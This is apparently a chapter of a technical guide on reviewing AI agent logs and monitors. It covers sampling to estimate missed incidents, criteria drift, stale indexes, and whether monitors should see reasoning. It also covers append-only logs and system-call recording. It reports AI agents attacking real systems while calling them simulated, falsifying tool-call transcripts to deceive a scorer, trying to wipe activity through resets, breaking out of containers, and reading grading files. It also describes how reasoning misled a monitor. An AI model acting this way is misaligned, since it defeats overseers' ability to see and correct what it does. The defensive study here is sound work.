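A plain random sample consists mostly of logs that almost certainly don't matter. *Stratified sampling* divides the unread logs into groups and samples more heavily from those that look more likely to matter. For example, the reviewers of the million logs could put the 20,000 that scored just below the filter's cutoff in one group and the remaining 960,000 unread logs in a second, then read 2,000 from the first and 1,000 from the second.

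Suppose the first group contains 60 relevant logs. The reviewers read a tenth of the group, so they should find about six of these logs and estimate 60 misses. A plain sample of 3,000 from all the unread logs would most likely include none of the 60. If the reviewers find six in the stratified sample, they can be 95% confident that the search missed at least 26 relevant logs and that its recall was therefore at most 78%.

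The drawback is that reviewers read fewer logs from the second group. If they read 1,000 of them and find nothing, the group could still contain up to about 2,900 misses, three times as many as the plain sample allowed in the whole collection. Stratified sampling is therefore a good way to find misses but a poor way to rule them out. Blair and Maron accepted the same trade-off when they sampled only the promising parts of their collection.

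*Importance sampling* takes the idea further by giving each log its own chance of selection, usually based on a model's score. To estimate the number of misses, the reviewer counts each relevant log in inverse proportion to that chance:

estimated misses = Σ 1/πᵢ

The sum runs over the relevant logs in the sample, and πᵢ is log *i*'s chance of being selected. A relevant log with a one-in-ten chance counts as 10, because on average nine others like it went unselected. The estimate is right on average as long as every log has some chance of selection, even if the scores are poor.

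But poor scores make any single estimate unreliable. If a relevant log had only a one in 960 chance of being sampled, sampling it adds 960 to the estimate, and missing it adds nothing. Updating the chances as reviewers learn where the relevant records are can limit this problem. *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* (2026) cites a method of this kind, which Li and Kanoulas proposed in 2020 for estimating how many relevant documents a review has yet to find.

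A team that reviews logs every week can apply the same principle by setting aside part of its time for randomly chosen ones. If it can read 200 logs a week, it could read the 180 that rank highest and 20 chosen at random from the rest. The team loses little, because it gives up only the logs ranked 181 to 200.

In return, the team finds out if the ranker has a serious blind spot. If the ranker overlooks a new behaviour that appears in 5% of the remaining logs, a sample of 20 random logs a week has a 64% chance of including it in the first week and a 98% chance within four weeks. Over a year, the chance is about 65% for a behaviour in one log in 1,000 and about 1% for a behaviour in one log in 100,000.

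The random logs also make better training data. If developers retrain a ranker only on the logs it selected, the training data leaves out the relevant logs it ranked too low, and the ranker may become more confident in the same mistakes. Training on random logs can help correct these mistakes, but developers need to keep some aside to test the new version.

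## What goes wrong when queries change or records mislead?

A recall figure applies only to the logs, query and software that a reviewer tested. All three change because developers release new models every few months, reviewers revise their definitions as they read, and engineers replace the index software. Logs can also be wrong about what happened, so even a search that finds every relevant log can lead to a false conclusion.

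### New models use new words

Models can describe similar conduct very differently. In four incidents reported by Anthropic, Claude models attacked real systems during test exercises. Mythos 5 repeatedly called its environment a simulation, while the internal research model decided it was on a full replica of the internet. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. The early version of Opus 4.6 never called its environment simulated, but in 87% of its reasoning passages it treated the machines it attacked as part of the exercise.

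A reviewer who had read only the Mythos 5 transcript might search for agents that dismiss a real system as simulated. That search would fit what Mythos 5 and the research model did, but would probably miss Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6.

Even a single model can give different excuses for the same kind of action. Anthropic recreated the situation in a simulated test, and Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. In about three-quarters of those harmful runs, its reasoning treated the whole environment as fake. In the other 30 or so, its reasoning treated the infrastructure as real but the people it dealt with as bots or actors.

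Queries about what models did should stay useful longer than queries about the excuses they gave. All four models contacted machines outside the exercise, so a search for outside addresses could find those contacts regardless of what the models wrote. But actions change too. For example, an OpenAI agent reached a public chatbot through DNS, the system that looks up website names.

Training a search tool on past cases doesn't solve the problem. The embedding models that Wikum and colleagues trained did badly on examples unlike their training data, and so did some deception probes.

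A monitor can also become less useful when a new model misbehaves less often, because false alarms then make up a larger share of the flags even though the monitor works exactly as before.

A fall in the number of alerts can be hard to interpret too. In Anthropic's simulated tests of whether models would try to break out of a restricted environment, Mythos 5 tried in 59% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in none. If alerts fell after such a release, the new model might be better behaved, or it might be misbehaving in ways the monitor doesn't detect. Reviewers have to read some of the unflagged logs to find out.

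Developers should also label a fresh set of transcripts from each new model and measure the monitor's errors on each one separately. Even a small set can help a lot, since McKenzie and colleagues improved their probes with as few as 32 labelled conversations from the new settings. Rare behaviour may not appear in ordinary logs for months, but a developer can try to provoke it in a simulation, as Anthropic did, and use the results as test cases. The model may word things differently in a real incident, so the developer should replace these cases with real ones when it finds them.

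### Reviewers change what they are looking for

Reading logs changes a reviewer's idea of what matters, which is often called *criteria drift*. For example, Dubois and colleagues widened their definition of refusal after seeing agents claim that tasks were unsolvable. Criteria drift isn't necessarily a mistake, because nobody can define a behaviour well before seeing examples of it.

In their investigation of the Hugging Face attack, Wijk and colleagues ran twelve model-based searches over their transcripts, each for a different kind of behaviour. They developed eight on their second visit to OpenAI and four on their third. An early search for deception did not detect that agents had falsified records of their own tool calls. The investigators discovered this in follow-up work, added a search for tampering, and found at least 96 transcripts with falsified calls. If they had stopped after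 the second visit, they could have truthfully reported that they had searched for deception, and readers might have assumed that this covered falsified records.

One of the twelve searches looked for agents communicating outside the main message board, and another looked for agents trying to delete or change messages. The second search found agents communicating by editing the descriptive fields attached to files, which the first search had missed.

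Definitions can also draw finer distinctions than the software applying them can reliably make. A language model sorted the agents' messages into 56 kinds of work, but it was very unreliable at distinguishing attempts to tamper with transcripts from attempts to trick the scorer directly. Wijk and colleagues merged the two groups to avoid false precision. The combined total is more trustworthy, but readers can't learn from it how many of the messages were about tampering with transcripts.

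To keep results comparable, reviewers should store every query with its date, exact wording, definition of a relevant log, scanner model and a list of the logs searched. Suppose a team counts 40 refusals in May, widens its definition of a refusal, and counts 65 in June. Running the June query on the May logs would show how much of the rise came from the new definition. If that query returns 62 refusals for May, then under the same definition refusals rose by only three.

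Running a new query on old logs can also reveal old incidents. Anthropic's fourth incident happened in January, but the company didn't find it until August. Logs kept for only six months would have been deleted by then.

### Why an index goes out of date

Replacing an embedding model makes the old vectors useless for new queries, even if the new model is better, because the same numbers mean different things in the two models. For example, an old model might give a query and a matching log the same vector, (1, 0), and a new model might give both (0, 1). With either model, the similarity is 1. But if the software compares the new model's query vector with the old model's log vector, the similarity is 0.

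The operator therefore has to embed every log again, which means processing a billion tokens for the hacking evaluation described earlier. Old cutoffs also need checking, because a similarity of 0.8 may be high for one model and ordinary for another. The safest approach is to keep the old index for a while, run past queries on both indexes, and look at the relevant logs that only one of them finds.

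Probes have the same limitation because a probe's weights apply to the activations of one model. Each new model needs a new probe, and its scores may not be comparable with the old probe's.

Word searches go out of date more slowly, but their scores also change as the collection grows. In the earlier example, "pypi" occurred in 200 of a million logs, and a single mention in a log of average length scored 8.5. If another million logs arrive and the word occurs in 100,000 of the two million, the same log scores 3.0. A saved alert for scores of 8 or more would no longer flag it.

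Stored scanner results and probe scores don't help with new questions, so operators should keep the original text as well.

Each time engineers change the index or the scanner, they should rerun a fixed set of old queries with known answers to find out quickly whether the change broke anything. Reviewers still need fresh labels, because the old queries don't test whether the system finds new kinds of behaviour.

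### Should a monitor see the model's reasoning?

After its hacking incidents, Anthropic tested whether its two-stage offline monitor, with Opus 4.8 as the first stage, would have caught them. The monitor is mainly meant to catch catastrophic sabotage, but Anthropic also relies on it to catch unusually reckless actions like these.

The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, so Anthropic concludes that the monitor would probably have missed the incident. Mythos 5 had stated in its reasoning that the environment was simulated, which led the monitor to treat the attack as permitted. When Anthropic gave the monitor only the user's messages, the tool calls and their results, and not the reasoning, the share of flagged actions rose to about 50%.

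For the internal research model, the reasoning had the opposite effect. The monitor would have flagged that incident, but probably only because the model noticed the harm it had caused and wrote about it. The monitor did not flag the user's messages, tool calls or tool results. Anthropic suggests the harm may have been hard to recognise from the transcript alone.

Hiding the reasoning would therefore have helped catch Mythos 5 but would probably have left the research model undetected. The monitor also flagged about 50% of Opus 4.7's actions during its attack. This is less surprising because that model's reasoning correctly identified the target as a real company.

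The difference between a 1% and a 50% flag rate matters even more when a monitor reads only a sample. Suppose an attack takes 1,000 actions, and an operator samples 0.2% of them for the monitor to judge separately. The chance of at least one flag is about 2% if the monitor flags 1% of the actions it reads, and about 63% if it flags 50%.

One remedy is to run the monitor both with and without the reasoning, and to investigate if either version raises a flag. This would have caught all three incidents, but it would also produce the false alarms of both versions. Legitimate hacking exercises involve many actions that look harmful without an explanation. Before adopting the version without reasoning, a developer would need to know how often it flags exercises in which the agent stayed within bounds.

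Another approach is to treat admissions and excuses differently. A monitor has good reason to raise an alert when a model writes that it has damaged a real system, but it should check any claim that the system is simulated against the tool results. An Anthropic experiment suggests that such a check could work. Researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the tool results from the incident one at a time, without the earlier context. These copies were much more likely than the original agent to read the results as evidence of a real system. The model was the same, so the earlier context must have affected its interpretation.

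The choice of monitoring model may also matter. Anthropic inserted questions into the transcripts and had nine models answer them as if they had been the agent. Mythos 5.1 acknowledged that the systems were real about 65% of the time on the Mythos 5 transcripts and about 79% of the time on the research-model transcripts. Opus 4.8, the model behind the offline monitor, was among the lowest, at no more than about 22%. These results suggest that Anthropic should test several models as monitors, but they don't prove that Mythos 5.1 would be a better one, because answering as the agent is a different task from monitoring it.

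Anthropic also tried two systems that it had built for other purposes. Auto mode is a feature of Claude Code that blocks dangerous actions, and the cyber classifiers stop customers from using Claude for hacking. The three systems gave very different results:

| System | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline monitor, with reasoning | Flagged about 1% of actions | Flagged about 50% of actions | Flagged the incident, probably because the model described the harm |
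| Auto mode | Would have denied 66% of actions | Would have denied 55% | Would have denied 7% |
| Cyber classifiers, judging actions only | Flagged over 40% of turns | Flagged over 40% of turns | Flagged over 40% of turns |

Auto mode did well on the incident the offline monitor missed, but badly on one the monitor would have caught. The cyber classifiers caught everything, but they also flagged many turns before the models had reached the public internet. Anthropic doesn't use the classifiers or auto mode in hacking evaluations because they raise too many flags.

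Anthropic says it will soon make its offline monitoring more robust to biased reasoning. In the meantime, it runs an additional classifier on its internal traffic, instructed to look for incidents like these. It also found that its new real-time monitors catch the behaviour reliably. But Anthropic built those monitors after the incidents to detect this kind of escape, so the result is weak evidence of how well they would handle an unfamiliar kind.

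### When the transcript itself is false

A log that contains a model's excuses still accurately records what the model wrote, but in the Hugging Face attack, some agents falsified the record of what they did. They wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had solved their tasks, so they looked for ways to make their cheating look legitimate.

The agents developed these techniques together over several days. At first they could only add false text to a command's output. By 11 July, they could hide the real output, and later that day they could make the transcript show one command while the computer ran another. In one test, an agent appeared to run a command that should have printed "REAL", but the transcript showed the output "SPOOFTEST".

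Wijk and colleagues found clear evidence of falsified tool calls in 96 of about 1,300 transcripts (about 7%). This is a minimum, because their search missed several cases they knew about, including falsified calls by the agent that had started the main message board. Much of the tampering happened in background processes, which were hard for the language model reading the transcripts to follow.

All the cases they found were small, obvious tests. They looked for subtler falsification and for agents that had falsified many calls to achieve something, and found neither. They can't rule these out, because an agent that falsified its transcript well enough would leave no sign of it there. But they think such an agent would have been far better at falsification than the ones they saw, and they would have expected to find some cases in between.

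The 7% of transcripts with falsified calls can still be useful to reviewers. In most of them, the falsified calls were a tiny part of a very long record, which also included the earlier actions the agents had to take to set up the deception. The main risk comes after the set-up, when a reviewer can no longer be sure that a command ran as shown.

The reliability of each part of a transcript depends on where it was recorded. A developer's own servers usually record what the model writes, while tool results come from a computer that the agent may be able to alter. The agents' techniques did not let them see any output missing from the transcript. For these tool calls, the transcript is good evidence of what the agent saw but weak evidence of what the computer did.

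The agents' written reasoning was especially useful here. They did not seem to try to falsify it, although a scorer with the full transcript could have read it too. They often wrote openly about wanting to deceive the scorer, and a separate search found no sign that they had planned to manipulate their reasoning to deceive it. Hiding the reasoning would have helped with Mythos 5, but here it would have deprived the investigators of some of their clearest evidence of intent.

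Missing activity is also hard to interpret. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 3% to 4% of the agents' activity after they found the message board was lost when their containers (the isolated environments they worked in) reset. Most of this loss probably had innocent causes, but some agents tried to trigger a reset on purpose to wipe recent activity from their transcripts. The investigators saw no evidence that any succeeded.

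### Text that misleads a search

Someone who can get text into a log can try to influence how software ranks that record. They might make a harmless record look relevant, so that reviewers waste time on it, or make a harmful one look routine. Embedding models and language-model rankers are vulnerable because they score a record by its text. Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026) warn in *AgentSpy* that hostile text in a tool's output can mislead a language model that reads the transcript. An agent may pick up such text from a website rather than write it.

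Text can mislead a search without targeting the search software. For example, the malicious change that an agent submitted to a private Hugging Face project was titled "Draft: CI diagnostics", which suggests routine testing. A search that ranked changes by their titles would have put it near the bottom. A reviewer can reduce this risk by ranking changes by what they do and checking whether their titles and summaries are accurate.

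Names can also mislead. Anyone could post to the agents' message board under any name. On 13 July, one agent accidentally impersonated another and set off an unwanted action. The investigators were unsure at first whether each name belonged to a single agent. They became more confident once they had nearly complete transcripts and could trace almost any message to its writer.

An agent can even create the source it cites. Bühler and colleagues describe a case that OpenAI disclosed, in which an agent already had the correct data on its own computer but needed a web address that its browser tool could cite. Without permission, it uploaded the data to a public website to get one. A reviewer who followed the citation would find a page that fully supports the answer, and could learn only from the upload log that the agent had put it there. A claim-by-claim check should therefore establish who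 created each source and when.

### Records that the agent doesn't control

The best way to check a transcript is to compare it with a record that the agent didn't produce. Bühler and colleagues built AgentSpy for this purpose. It runs an agent in an isolated environment and records network traffic and *system calls*, the requests that programs make to the operating system when they open a file, start another program or connect to the internet.

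These records contain details that a transcript leaves out. If an agent runs a script that reads the user's private keys and uploads them, the transcript may show only the command that started the script. AgentSpy also records the files the script opened and the machines it contacted. It records this activity for every program the agent starts, whether or not the agent could predict what the program would do.

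The researchers tested AgentSpy with three language models on 77 tasks, running each task three times. Even when all three runs of a task passed the usual tests of the final result, those tests had missed problems in how the agent worked. The agent had done things unrelated to the task in 18% of cases, read the files used for grading in 7%, and not used the guidance that developers had supplied in 17%.

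In a separate security test, fixed rules applied to the system calls detected four of five categories of attack, and the researchers found no significant slowdown from the monitoring. The rules raised no false alarms in 50 runs, but that is too few runs to rule out a false-alarm rate of up to about 6%, which would be unmanageable for an operator with a million runs a month. Fixed rules have an advantage over a language model because no explanation in the agent's reasoning can change their result. But they can't take intent into account, and they miss anything they don't cover.

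With such a record, software can check whether every command in a transcript has a matching program start, and whether every outside connection has a command that explains it. In the "REAL" example, this check would show that the command in the transcript never ran.

Recording an agent's actions works only if the agent can't reach the recorder. The OpenAI agents broke out of their containers and into the surrounding virtual machine, where they replaced part of the system that ran their tool calls. AgentSpy records inside the isolated environment, so an agent that took full control of that environment might be able to interfere with the recording. Network records kept on a separate machine would be harder to alter.

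The records also need accurate times. Wijk and colleagues estimated the times missing from OpenAI's transcripts from moments when an agent saw a clock. In about 139,000 checks against known times, the median error was 12 seconds and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, but the worst was off by about nine hours. An operator can avoid this work by recording an exact time and a run number for every action as it happens.

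### Protecting logs from later changes

An *append-only log* lets software add records but not change or delete earlier ones. One way to make changes detectable is to give each record a hash that depends on the record and on the previous hash:

*h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *r*ᵢ)

Here *r*ᵢ is record number *i*, and H is a function for which nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same output. If someone changes record 50, its hash and every later hash change. An auditor who kept a copy of the latest hash can recalculate the chain and see that the result no longer matches the copy. The copy has to be stored separately from the log, because an intruder who controls the whole log could recalculate every hash or delete the last records.

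The Hugging Face investigation provides some evidence that keeping logs out of an agent's reach works. Agents often edited or deleted the log files inside their containers, but this did not affect the transcripts that investigators later read, because OpenAI recorded those separately. Many agents realised that the files they could reach were probably not the ones that counted.

The message board was less well protected. By 19 July, agents had administrator access to a cluster of machines running its server, and OpenAI copied the board's contents on 20 July. Wijk and colleagues think agents are unlikely to have significantly altered the messages, because none of the observed attempts succeeded, but they can't rule it out. They could have checked if OpenAI had sent a copy of each message to a separate log as it arrived.

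An append-only log preserves false records as well as true ones. If an agent falsifies a tool result before the software logs it, the hash proves only that nobody changed the false result after it was logged.

Digital signatures prove who wrote a record, but not that it is accurate. The agents began signing messages on 13 July, after the accidental impersonation, and had sent 429 signed messages using 19 keys by the end of the day. At least one agent, however, seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature. An operator that signs its logs, as Kainan and Hershman propose, needs software that checks every signature automatically.

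### Using several searches, and reading at random

A person who wants to hide a record from one search method can tailor the text to that method. Hiding it from several methods is harder if the methods rely on different evidence. A word search, a model that reads the reasoning, a model that doesn't, and fixed rules applied to system calls are likely to fail in different ways. Using three language models from the same developer adds less protection, because the same excuse may mislead all three.

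Reviewers can also use system records to rank runs without relying on what the agent wrote. AgentSpy summarises each run by the commands it used, the files it accessed and the machines it contacted. In 92.2% of comparisons, repeated runs of one task were more similar to each other than the runs in a group that included a different task. A reviewer could therefore compare runs of the same task and start with those that differ most from the rest. This would miss misbehaviour that appears in every run, such as reading the same grading file.

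Reviewers should keep the results of each method separate and look closely at logs where the methods disagree. For example, if a monitor flags a run only when the reasoning is hidden from it, a person should check whether the reasoning contains a good explanation or just a persuasive one.

Random selection also protects against misleading logs, because nothing written in a log can change its chance of being chosen. But a person who reads a falsified transcript sees the same false output as a language model does, so reviewers should compare randomly selected transcripts with other records.

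Wijk and colleagues checked 100 random messages against the transcripts. They found the exact action that wrote 93 of them, identified a likely agent for another six, and could not trace the remaining one.

An operator could use the same approach to look for falsified tool calls. If 7.4% of transcripts contain at least one, a random sample of 40 has about a 95% chance of including an affected transcript. Software could compare every tool call in those 40 with the system records, so a person would need to read only the calls that don't match.
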